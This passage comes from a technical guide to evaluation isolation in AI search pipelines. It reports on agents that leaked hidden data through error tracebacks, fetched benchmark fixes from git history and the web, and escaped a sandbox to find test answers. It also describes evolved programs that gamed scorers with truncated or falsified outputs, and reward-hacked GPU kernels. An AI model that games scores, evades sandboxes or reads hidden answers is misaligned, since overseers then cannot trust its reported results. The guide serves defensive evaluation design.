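Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this protocol with the earlier practice, in which each agent chose its own validation split and reported its own score. They ran both on 30 competitions, mostly of medium difficulty, and measured the average percentile rank among the human entrants:

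| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The gains are 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 in the table, but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the advantage is clear with either pair of figures. The agents that scored themselves also stopped improving after the first day, while the others kept improving.

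Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from this that the earlier "overfitting" was mostly noise in the evaluation. They argue that if agents were fitting their candidates to the search set, choosing the final candidate by its search-set score would give worse test results as the search went on. The test results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched selection set instead made only a marginal difference.

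Inconsistent evaluation adds noise to the classifier's scores. If two equally good candidates are scored on different random sets of 1,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If they are scored on the same set and disagree on 5% of the examples, the standard error is 0.7 points. When agents choose their own splits, a weak candidate can win because it was scored on an easy one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also saw faulty scoring code give perfect validation scores on any split, which ruined the rest of the search.

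Their evidence shows only that real progress outweighed any overfitting over 72 hours. A candidate can improve steadily and still have an inflated score. Measuring the inflation would require comparing each winner's score on the search set with its score on the selection set. The comparison with self-scoring also can't show how much of the gain came from isolation, because it changes several things at once, including who computes the score, whether the labels are hidden and whether the split is fixed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more compute.

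Part of the 9-to-13-point medal gain is probably luck that no selection rule could have captured. Choosing candidates by their test scores and then reporting those same scores produces the inflation described earlier. With 1,000 equally good classifiers, this method would appear to gain 4.1 points over an honest choice, even though none was better than the others. With the new protocol, the gap between the pipeline's choice and the best choice by test score was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72, but this gap isn't directly comparable with a medal rate.

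*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) does report selection losses in medals. In 330 of 450 runs, the system produced a medal-winning candidate at some point, and in 311 of those it still had one selected at the end. A final review of the stored candidates raised this to 319. Selection therefore lost a medal in about 4% of all runs before the review and 2% after it, well below the earlier figure, though the agents were different.

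*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a modest but not negligible gap between validation and test results. Six search agents each made 100 attempts at 18 machine-learning research tasks, seeing only validation results, and the framework tested the best candidate once at the end. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's measure, the agents' average test improvements ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, and the average gap ranged from 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2 to 0.045 for OpenEvolve. The gap is an absolute difference, so it includes cases where the test result was better than the validation result, and overfitting explains only part of it.

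### Error messages and the AgenticEvolve audit

A score reveals something about the labels because it depends on them, even though the candidate never receives them. An error message can contain anything the candidate has in memory, including the test inputs, as EPLB's printed workloads did. It can also reveal where the evaluator's files are, because a Python traceback lists the path of each file involved.

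Peng and colleagues audited their AgenticEvolve runs for both kinds of leak. They searched the recorded programs, outputs and model reasoning for suspicious patterns and reviewed each match by hand. The first part of the audit covered 90 runs on two tasks, bin packing and scheduling jobs on machines. In these runs, the agent still received the full traceback when an evaluation failed.

Of the 131 failed evaluations, 120 exposed the evaluator's full path. No program in these runs used that path or read a file outside its own temporary directory, and the agents' recorded reasoning never mentioned the evaluator's file. The system had no operating-system sandbox to block such reads, so the file went unread only because the agents wrote no program that opened it.

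Two runs used error messages to send back results. Both came from a version of the system in which the agent couldn't run its own experiments. In one, the agent first tested whether its error text would come back. It then submitted a program that simulated about 150 packing rules on sequences it had generated itself and returned their ranking in an error message. In the other, the program returned its internal counters at the end of a real evaluation. Neither message contained hidden item sizes, but the first agent had used the evaluator to run experiments it couldn't run itself.

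Three other analyses tried and failed to reconstruct the hidden instances from the returned scores, either by testing random seeds or by trying to work out the reference rule that the scheduling scores are measured against. In one bin-packing run, the agent claimed to have found the seed that produced the hidden sequences, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched. Item sizes range over 81 whole numbers, so random guessing would match about 1.2%.

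One leak did succeed, in a separate set of runs where agents had to discover scientific equations. One task, BPG18, describes a population whose growth rate rises and falls with a fixed frequency. The agent in the restricted version wasn't supposed to see the training data. After a traceback revealed the evaluator's path, the agent's later candidates searched the task directory, loaded the training file, fitted the equation and returned the results in error messages. The fitted frequency then spread to the other two islands when the islands exchanged programs.

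Peng and colleagues responded by returning only the type of error and its line in the program, with an explanation if the evaluator itself had rejected the program. They also added a check that rejects candidates that call file functions or import anything except two mathematical libraries. When they repeated the restricted runs, 14 submissions tried to get values out of the evaluation. None obtained any data, partly because the evaluator passes symbols to the candidate instead of numbers and fits the constants itself, so even a message that got through would have contained no data.

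The agent still found the frequency on BPG18, this time from the scores. It wrote a trial value into each program and used the fit error it got back to choose the next one. It began at its 54th submission and had the correct value, 0.77605, by its 107th. This was legitimate because the task was to fit those data. But the same procedure would work on a hidden test set, and removing error messages wouldn't prevent it.

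An error type and a line number can also leak information about the test data. A program could contain 1,000 lines that can each raise an error, with the test inputs determining which one does. Each failure would then reveal about ten bits, as much as an exact score on 1,000 labels. AgenticEvolve limits the total leakage by counting failed submissions against the agent's budget. An operator can reduce it further by telling the agent only that a candidate failed on the hidden data, and having the agent debug on practice data.

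## Network denial and published answers

An internet connection can undo much of the protection described so far. Test data that the operator keeps out of a sandbox may also be on a public website, and a candidate with a connection can send out anything it reads.

### What a connection lets in and out

Suppose the classifier's 1,000 test examples came from a public dataset. The agent's container has no labels, but an agent with internet access can download the labelled dataset and copy it into `candidate.py`. The candidate then looks up the label for each test input. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination.

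*Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), a paper from Scale AI, measured how often this happens to agents with web search on three question-answering benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a labelled copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. NIST describes this as a 15% drop in the models' performance and doesn't mention that it applies only to the contaminated questions. A 15-point drop on 3% of the questions lowers overall accuracy by less than half a point. The paper's other tests suggest that Hugging Face wasn't the only source of answers, so blocking one host only partly prevents contamination.

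Older tests leak more because more websites have copied them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a web-searching agent on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from medical exams, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got over 95% of those right, compared with 84% of the questions where its searches found only links related to the benchmark. Web access raised its accuracy on the whole set from 72% to 87%. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, leaks account for roughly 3 of those 15 points and ordinary research accounts for the others. An operator who cuts the connection also loses the benefit of that research.

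A candidate with network access could also send data out of the sandbox. It could upload the test inputs to a site that the agent reads later, or send each input to an outside language model and return the replies as its own guesses. In the second case, the score would measure the outside model.

According to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, some web services create lasting pages from the queries they receive, so a later agent may find what an earlier one searched for.

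### Which sandboxes can be offline

The candidate's sandbox can usually run without network access, because the pipeline can supply the inputs and libraries the candidate needs before the run starts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues run AgentDiscover's candidates offline, except in two configurations that can't disable the network, one using the container tool Enroot and the other using no container.

The search agent is harder to take offline because its model usually runs on the provider's servers. Its sandbox needs a connection if the program that calls the model runs inside it. In AgentDiscover, that program is a command-line agent such as Claude Code, running inside the agent's container.

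*Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how METR's evaluation software, Hawk, uses a trusted program outside the sandbox to call the model and run the agent's commands inside the sandbox. The sandbox has no key to the model and doesn't need a connection, so the agent can work offline. Command-line agents usually call the model and run commands from the same program, so the practical choice for them is a connection that reaches only the model provider.

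For the classifier, the operator could set up the network like this:

```
candidate's container   no network
agent's container       the model provider's host only
scorer                  no network
```

### Forms of restriction

Hawk has two isolation levels, and under both, a sandbox starts without internet access. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, at the `standard` level a task's author can open the network in the task's settings. At `strict`, only the settings for the whole run can open it. If the run's settings don't allow internet access but a task's settings do, Hawk stops the run at the start. This helps operators who run other people's tasks, because they don't have to find every network setting in each one.

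The `strict` level also removes most of the containers' privileges and puts a barrier between the sandbox and the host's kernel. A sandbox that uses a GPU can't have this barrier, so any search whose candidates train neural networks on a GPU runs without it. For untrusted code on a GPU, METR suggests other precautions, such as no internet access, closer monitoring or a dedicated machine.

Hawk's tightest setting cuts a container off from the internet, other containers and name lookups, which translate a host's name into its address. Lookups matter because a program can encode data in the name it looks up, and the request may carry that name to an outside server. The pipeline can still run commands in the container and copy files because it uses the container software's own controls. METR recommends this setting for a scorer or a hidden test set that runs alongside an agent with internet access.

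**Named hosts.** An operator can allow connections to a short list of hosts and block everything else. The list can't allow useful pages and block harmful ones on the same host, though. GitHub, for example, has both library documentation and the solutions to many coding tasks. It is also hard to notice when a needed host is missing from the list. At Hawk's `strict` level, connections to that host fail inside the sandbox, but Hawk itself reports no error, so a search agent could spend many turns trying to work around a missing download.

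A **filtering proxy** is a program that receives requests from the sandbox and decides which ones to forward. It can apply finer rules than a list of hosts and log the agent's requests. For hosts on the ordinary allow-list, Hawk's proxy accepts only the request types meant for reading, with almost no content attached. It makes an exception for downloading repositories from GitHub and two similar sites, but still blocks uploads to them. METR warns that a program can still send data out in the address of a page it requests. Docker's sandbox proxy restricts which domains a program can reach but doesn't inspect the traffic.

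A proxy can't restrict a program that bypasses it. Some sandboxes only set environment variables that specify which proxy to use, and programs can ignore them. *Proxy domains*, documentation from the sandbox vendor Blaxel, explains that Blaxel's filter depends on these variables by default and that a separate firewall rule forces all traffic through the proxy. In Hawk, a program that ignores the variables can't reach any of the named hosts.

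On a rented cloud machine, the operator should also block the cloud provider's metadata address, where an internal service can give programs credentials for the operator's account. Hawk's cluster always blocks it.

Agents often need a network connection only to install software. The operator can instead install the packages while building the container image and then run the image offline. The agent can't add a library that nobody anticipated, but an internal mirror with approved versions of many packages gives it more choice.

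Allowing a public package index is more convenient, but it can expose the answers to tasks based on real software, because the index also has later releases that contain the fix. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) shows an agent trying to download another release of the astronomy library Astropy to read the file it was supposed to repair. The command failed, but the post also reports that agents searched package registries, web archives and the code host Bitbucket for solutions.

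Operators can check the restrictions before a run by starting each container and trying to reach a host that should be blocked. Hawk doesn't run this test, so METR advises operators to read the final list of allowed hosts before a sensitive run. Even an enforced boundary can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to find test answers, as Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*.

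### Tools on the model provider's servers

An agent in an offline sandbox may still be able to search the web through its model. Several providers offer web search and code execution as part of the model service. When the model requests a search, the provider runs it on its own servers and returns the results to the model, bypassing the sandbox. Hawk's network rules don't cover these tools, and METR advises operators to treat enabling one as granting network access.

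An operator can turn on a model's own web search without realising it. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a web search tool that can use either an external search service or the model's own search. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, the model's own search is on by default if the operator hasn't set up an external service.

Two web tools in one product can also follow different rules. Anthropic's *Web tools* explains that when a company connects Claude Desktop to a model service of its choice, page fetching follows the company's list of allowed hosts, but web search runs on the model service's side.

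An agent that can read the key to its model could write its own request with web search turned on, even if the search tool has been removed from its program. The operator therefore needs to filter model requests too. Hawk sends them through a gateway that can reject requests that use the provider's search or fetch tools, or that give the provider's code execution network access. The gateway can also reject requests that refer to an image or file by its web address, since the provider would then fetch it. These checks apply only if the operator of the Hawk installation has turned them on, and they cover a whole run rather than individual tasks.

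### AgentDiscover's rule against lookups

AgentDiscover restricts network access less strictly for its search agent than for its candidates. Farahbakhsh and colleagues remove the web tools from the agent's program by default and instruct the agent in its prompt never to look up other results for the problem online, through web search, `curl`, `wget` or `git clone`. But the container keeps its network connection, so the agent can still download a published solution.

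Instructions reduce such lookups. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest anti-cheating prompt cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Adams and colleagues told an agent not to use online solutions or copy from the repository's history, and saw the behaviour decrease but not stop. They still consider the instruction useful because it makes clear what counts as cheating.

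An instruction is also easy to add, so an operator can use one alongside an enforced rule. For AgentDiscover, a proxy that forwards requests only to the model provider and rejects those that use the provider's web tools would enforce most of the restrictions in the prompt.

### Answers already in the sandbox

NIST points out that solution contamination can occur without internet search because the answer may already be in the container. The clearest examples come from SWE-bench and related benchmarks. Each task uses a copy of a public project's repository, with the files set back to their state before a bug fix. But Git, which manages the repository, stores every recorded version of the project. Unless someone removes the later versions, the fix is still in the copy, and an agent can find it with an ordinary history search.

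Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents doing this, according to NIST. Adams and colleagues found the same problem in SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's images, though not in its published images. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the other branches but kept tags, which are named pointers to particular versions and can still lead to the fix.

Agents that work in a copy of the project's repository can find deleted files in its history, including `evaluate.py` or `test_labels.csv` if someone once committed them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues avoid this by giving each new agent branch a fresh repository with no connection to the main project's history.

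Installed or cached software can also contain answers. If a task asks for a repair to a library, a newer version of that library elsewhere in the image may include the repair. Sometimes the software only reveals that a fix exists. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the command-line tool jq using the installed copy. According to Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the bug didn't appear because the image contained a later version. The agent worked out that someone had already fixed the bug, so it looked for the fix.

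### Cursor's strict harness

In the June 2026 post, Jain also measures how much these leaks affect scores. Jain works at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor built an AI auditor to read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved rather than worked out. The model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

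Cursor then reran its tests in a stricter environment. Before the agent starts, this environment deletes the repository's history and creates a new repository with a single version, restoring the original history only for scoring. A proxy blocks all network access except to a list of package registries.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard environment | Strict environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
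| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions also change the ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the standard environment and behind both in the strict one.

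If 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro were retrieved, those solutions account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. The strict environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the lookup, unless it found the answers in a package registry. An audit that counts lookups can therefore overstate how much they raise the score.

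Cursor removed the history and most of the network at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop. The strict environment also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, which may explain part of the drop. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each benchmark, which suggests that losing documentation matters little, at least for that model. Cursor also used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history.

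### Poolside's SWE-Bench Pro run

Adams and colleagues came across the problem while training the model Laguna M.1 at Poolside, another company that develops coding models. Over one weekend, the training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put the model first on the leaderboard. The earlier score was about 44% if the 20% means percentage points, or about 53% if it is a relative increase. The model's scores on other benchmarks didn't show the same jump. The agent had been reading fixes from the repository's history.

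Poolside removed the later history from the task images, but Adams and colleagues give no score after the fix, so the size of the leak is less certain than in Cursor's comparison. When they reviewed more runs, they found agents trying to download the original projects from GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because other parts of the system needed it to install software and agents had good reasons to read library source code. The block still worked well for the SWE-bench family, although agents then tried other sites.

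Adams and colleagues conclude that changes to benchmarks can't solve the problem while agents have network access, because reference solutions will always be online somewhere. They couldn't block the web entirely because some of their tasks need it, including one that starts with downloading a video, and because they want to measure how well agents search for context. Neither reason applies to a search pipeline for the classifier.

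### How far the findings carry over to search

Cursor's and Poolside's figures come from coding benchmarks in which every task has a published fix. Many search pipelines look for something better than any published result, which an agent can't find by looking it up. An agent that downloads the best known circle packing can match the record but still has to improve on it. For this kind of problem, published work can be a legitimate starting point. Farahbakhsh and colleagues let both AgentDiscover and CORAL search the web on two mathematical tasks, AC1 and AC2. On AC1, AgentDiscover improved on the best published bound.

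The figures are more relevant when a pipeline works on a problem with known answers, such as a classifier for a public dataset. They also matter when researchers compare search methods, because one method can outscore the others by finding the published solution. If two pipelines have different web access, the difference in their scores partly reflects that access.

A search also gives an agent many more chances to find an answer than a benchmark does. If each candidate independently has a 1% chance of containing a looked-up solution, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates contains one is 63%. The archive then keeps any such candidate as a high-scoring parent. Jain also notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping. Search agents often get similar instructions because the operator wants them to keep improving the score.

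Poolside's case is closer to a search pipeline than the other company's, because reinforcement learning and search both favor whatever earns a high score. But reinforcement learning changes the model itself, while most search pipelines change only the programs the model sees. The rates from either company are therefore a poor guide to how often a particular search agent would look up an answer.

Blocking lookups is sometimes the wrong choice. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that when a task takes place on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested. A search pipeline can often keep the useful part of web access without a live connection if the operator downloads relevant papers and documentation before the run, removes anything that contains the test data, and puts the files in the agent's workspace. Every pipeline in a comparison can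 then receive the same files.

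## Score exploits that isolation does not stop

Isolation ensures that the operator's code computes the score from the operator's data, but not that the score measures performance on the task. Suppose the classifier separates spam from ordinary email, and 870 of the 1,000 test messages are ordinary. A program that always answers `ordinary` scores 0.870, the same as the genuine classifier did earlier. It hasn't read a label, changed a file or opened a connection, so no isolation layer blocks it, and the pipeline keeps it as a parent.

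The operator has to change the scorer to deal with such programs. Here it is enough to average the accuracy on spam and the accuracy on ordinary mail, which gives the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

### Outputs that the scorer never checked

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found two evaluators that gave high scores to outputs that weren't solutions. In Signal Processing, a candidate filters a signal, and the evaluator compares the result with a hidden clean version. The score rewards a high correlation between the two and a smooth output with few slope reversals (points where the output switches between rising and falling).

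The evaluator did not check the length of the output, so one candidate scored 0.9259 by returning two samples instead of a whole signal. The output had no slope reversals because a reversal takes at least three samples. The correlation was almost perfect because two points always lie on a straight line, so the candidate only had to get the direction right.

The classifier's scorer would have the same flaw if it divided by the number of guesses instead of by 1,000. A candidate could then return only its most confident guess and score 1.000. The scorer shown earlier prevents this by requiring exactly 1,000 strings.

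In LLM-SQL, a candidate rearranges a table before a language model processes it row by row. If consecutive rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse earlier work, and the score mostly measures this reuse. One candidate discarded the table and returned one long constant row, repeated as many times as the table had rows. Every row after the first matched the previous one exactly, and the candidate scored 0.994. The best legitimate rearrangement that Farahbakhsh and colleagues found scored 0.737.

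Cheng and colleagues, who used the same task, had already prohibited this in writing, stating that a candidate may change only the order of the table's rows and fields, not which ones it includes. But the evaluator that Farahbakhsh and colleagues adapted never compared the returned table with the original.

They now check an output's shape, contents, completeness and use of resources before scoring it. For these two tasks, the main checks could look like this:

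```
# Signal Processing
require(len(output) == expected_length)
require(every value in output is a finite number)

# LLM-SQL
require(count_rows(output) == count_rows(original_table))
```

Here `count_rows` lists each distinct row and how often it occurs, ignoring the order of its fields. The scorer has to load `original_table` from its own storage, because a copy that passed through the candidate's process could have changed. These checks take little time compared with running a candidate.

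### When the correct answer scores badly

Even with the length check, the Signal Processing score penalises the true signal's own oscillations as if they were noise. The exact clean signal therefore scores only 0.727, and a candidate can beat it by smoothing too much.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran five search systems with the corrected evaluator. The systems' best scores ranged from 0.7286 for OpenEvolve to 0.7948 for AgentDiscover, and a perfect answer would have scored lower than all five. AgentDiscover's lead shows that it is better at raising this score, but is weak evidence of which system recovers signals best. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the measure so that their results would stay comparable with earlier work. An operator with a new task doesn't need that comparability and could instead score the average squared distance from the clean signal, which is zero only for the exact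 signal.

Before a search starts, an operator can often find such faults by scoring a few known answers. A reference solution should score at or near the top. An empty output, a constant output and the shortest output that the scorer can read should fail or score badly. This check takes minutes and would have exposed all three faults in these two tasks. Open problems usually have no known best answer, but the operator can still score the outputs that should do badly.

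### Work that a candidate can skip

Cheng and colleagues used an evaluator with a similar gap for EPLB, the load-balancing task. They measured balance by dividing the average load on a processor by the highest load on any processor. One candidate achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, the sub-networks it was supposed to place. A language model served this way would be missing most of its experts, but the ratio depends only on how even the load is. They fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

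That requirement is easy to write once someone has seen the exploit, but easy to forget beforehand, because nobody who runs such a model would think of leaving out its experts. One way to find missing checks is to ask whether the evaluator requires the candidate's output to include everything the candidate received. The evaluators did not require this for the table's rows, EPLB's experts or the data in Cloudcast, the transfer-planning task mentioned earlier.

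Cheng and colleagues also recommend combining several measures, such as correctness and efficiency, and adding tests that try to break a candidate. The test cases also need to vary. In a task about running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time, they limited the evaluation to a single pattern of availability. The resulting programs did worse on unseen workloads. This involved no cheating, since the score covered only part of the task.

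A stricter scorer rejects more candidates, including some that contain good ideas. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero. Their evidence comes from failures that the search could repair. In LLM-SQL, for example, one candidate hit the 600-second limit, but after a repair it took 2.6 seconds and was the best program of its run. But a partial score for incomplete work gives the search something new to exploit. It is safer to rank every invalid program below every valid one and let the search repair crashes and timeouts separately.

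### Exploits in a comparison of search methods

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much such exploits can distort research results. Their main question was whether building on earlier programs works better than asking the model for a new program every time. They analysed 600 recorded runs, 40 for each of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on each of five tasks. Each run used GPT-5 mini and lasted 200 iterations. For comparison, they generated 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

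Oved and colleagues gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of tokens, whereas researchers usually give both the same number of candidates. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, so each candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent one. Matching tokens therefore allows independent sampling about six times as many attempts.

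They also audited the best program from each run. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sends none of the data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that understates its own cost | 2 of 113 |
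| Prism | A placement that serves 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid solutions | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle | No invalid solutions | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical tasks had no such problem because their scorers check the whole solution. In the Heilbronn task, for example, the candidate places points inside a triangle, and the scorer rejects any result with a point outside it.

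In transaction scheduling, the score measures throughput, so a program can exploit it by scheduling only three transactions, 1% of the job, which finish almost immediately. This exploit scored 21,277, while the best complete schedule scored about 4,400. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of the candidates got that score. Removing duplicates wouldn't have helped, because the programs' texts differed. At about 33,000 tokens per candidate, the run used more than two million tokens on those 69 programs.

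Only 3 of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs ended with this exploit, but researchers often report the best of many runs, so a single exploit can decide the result. The audit reduced AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over independent sampling at equal cost from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its best programs scheduled every transaction.

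Leaving these few programs in would have changed the paper's conclusion. With the exploits removed, evolution's average advantage across the 15 combinations of system and task is 7% at equal token use. Restoring the transaction and Cloudcast exploits would raise it to about 35%. Counting tokens instead of candidates has a much smaller effect, lowering the audited average from 9% to 7%. The advantage also depends on the model. On the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 30% after the same audit.

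The exploits also depend on the model. None of Gemini's best programs had an incomplete transaction schedule, but three of them understated their costs in Cloudcast. One model may therefore exploit an evaluator that another never does.

A task's absence from a published list of faults doesn't show that it is free of them either. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used versions of transaction scheduling and Cloudcast and name neither among their affected tasks, but they didn't attempt an exhaustive audit. However, AgentDiscover's transaction score of 4,651 is close to that of the best complete schedule in the other study and far below the exploit's score.

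### Why running Cloudcast again gives the same score

Oved and colleagues reran suspicious programs and checked their output. For transaction scheduling, they counted the transactions in the schedule, and for Cloudcast, they measured the share of the data that arrived. Cloudcast plans with understated costs passed this check because they delivered all the data.

A Cloudcast plan includes data about the network links it uses, and the simulator calculates the cost from that data instead of looking up the prices in the network it gave the candidate. If the candidate writes lower prices into its plan, the calculated cost falls. Running the program again produces the same plan and the same low cost, so Oved and colleagues could detect the exploit only by comparing the links in the plan with those in the original network. One plan that used the exploit had been EvoX's best result, and removing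 it reduced EvoX's advantage from 8% to 5%.

A clean copy of the simulator would make the same mistake, even on a separate machine, because the false prices reach it inside a legitimate result. The operator should restrict a plan to naming its links and have the scorer supply their prices, so that the candidate cannot falsify them.

Oved and colleagues audited finished runs by going through each one in order and rerunning a candidate only if it would have beaten the best valid score so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. The audit corrects only the reported result, because by then the search has already built on the exploits. In the three affected transaction-scheduling runs, the exploit had filled the whole upper part of the archive, and they had to drop those runs. They recommend storing a coverage figure with every candidate, such as the number of transactions in its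 schedule. The Prism logs already contained one, so they could exclude the invalid programs without rerunning anything.

### Fast in the test, slow in use

Checking the output doesn't help if the output is valid but the test is too narrow. In KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU programming, an agent replaces part of a neural network with a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The benchmark checks the numerical results and times the kernel by itself on a fixed test input. A kernel can do well on this test and still slow down or crash inside a real model.

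Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used this difference to measure reward hacking. Their system, AIDE², is a search pipeline whose candidates are research agents. An outer agent rewrites the code of the current best research agent. The new version then works on a fixed set of research tasks, none involving GPU kernels, and sees only public scores. The pipeline keeps the new version if its results on hidden data beat those of the current best. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the pipeline accepted seven.

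Srikanth and colleagues then had several versions optimise kernels for the isolated timing. They put these kernels into the training loops of three kinds of neural network, for 38 kernel and training-loop pairs in total, and averaged the speeds over three repeats. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in the isolated test and then either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

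| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% | 21 |
| Version from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| The company's own agent, developed by people | 39% | 15 |

The final version differs from the company's own agent by only three pairs, which is too few to call the final version better. The drop of nine pairs from the starting version is more convincing, but it comes from a single search run. The definition also includes kernels that were written with no attempt to cheat but lose most of their speedup on inputs other than the fixed test input. This hardly matters to an operator, since the kernel is useless either way, but it means the rates don't show how often the agents tried to trick the benchmark.

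Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is that the final version adds an instruction to every request for code, telling the model that private data will determine the score and asking for robust, general solutions. A new rule for choosing among candidates can't be the cause, at least on the other benchmarks, because replaying those runs showed that the rule never changed a choice.

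The final version also patches an evaluator. One task's private scoring script failed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the patch stops this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch shows that a candidate could change how its own private scoring ran. Patched versions may also have received better grades than unpatched ones for reasons unrelated to research ability. If the evaluator had been isolated, the agent could only have reported the fault, and the operator could have fixed the script and rescored every version.

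### Reviewing candidates before selection

No operator will foresee every missing check, so some pipelines add a reviewer. In Vesper, a separate agent session reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper excludes flagged candidates from the pool of possible parents, so the search never builds new candidates on an exploit that the reviewer catches. An audit at the end would be too late to prevent this. Ishibashi and colleagues also found that more capable models exploited the scorer more often, so the need for a reviewer may grow as models improve.

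Some of the reviewer's mistakes affect the search more than others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and the reviewer catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest candidates. It removes 18 exploits and 49 honest candidates. The two exploits it misses can still dominate parent selection, and a reviewer that accepted a parent will probably accept its descendants too. So when the reviewer catches an exploit, the pipeline should recheck the exploit's ancestors and their other descendants.

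Some exploits are also hard to recognise from the code. A reviewer can easily spot a program that returns a constant table, but a filter that smooths too much looks like any other filter, and a kernel that suits only one input size looks like ordinary optimisation. The reviewer needs a full statement of the task. If the statement omits the required output length, the reviewer may accept a program that outputs only two samples. Comments are another risk, since they can contain a persuasive explanation of why a shortcut is legitimate. The pipeline can remove them before the review with almost no effort.

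Reviewing every valid candidate takes an extra agent session per candidate. The operator could instead review only candidates that would beat the best accepted score so far. If the count from Oved and colleagues is typical, that would mean about six reviews in a 200-candidate run. However, exploits with lower scores could still become parents of later candidates.

An operator can at least read the winning program. Cheng and colleagues obtained programs that averaged 262 lines with OpenEvolve and 458 with another system, ShinkaEvolve, and they report that they could easily understand the solutions in all their case studies. Reading only the winner protects the published result, but exploits can still affect the search that led to it.

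### What automatic tests would catch

Automatic tests avoid the reviewer's judgment, but each one covers only certain exploits. Hashing the evaluator's files reveals none of the exploits in this section, because no candidate changed a file. Testing on new data is less useful than it may seem, because many of these exploits work on any data:

| Exploit | New data, same scorer | Complete output check |
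|---|---|---|
| Two-sample signal | Misses it | Catches it |
| Constant table | Misses it | Catches it |
| 3 of 300 transactions | Misses it | Catches it |
| False prices in Cloudcast | Misses it | Catches it, if the scorer compares the links with its own network |
| Signal with too much smoothing | Misses it | Misses it |
| Kernel that is fast only in the test | Catches it if the new inputs differ enough | Misses it |

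A constant table scores just as well on a new table as on the old one. Held-out data mainly catches candidates that memorise answers or overfit the visible cases. To catch a flaw in the measure, the operator needs a second measure that doesn't share it, which for the kernels was speed inside a real training loop and for the signals could be distance from the clean version.

A second measure usually takes more time or compute than the first, which is often why the pipeline doesn't use it for every candidate. For example, timing a kernel as part of a network's training run takes far longer than timing the kernel alone. The operator can run the second measure on the current best candidate at intervals, without showing the agent the results, and pause the search if the two measures start to diverge.

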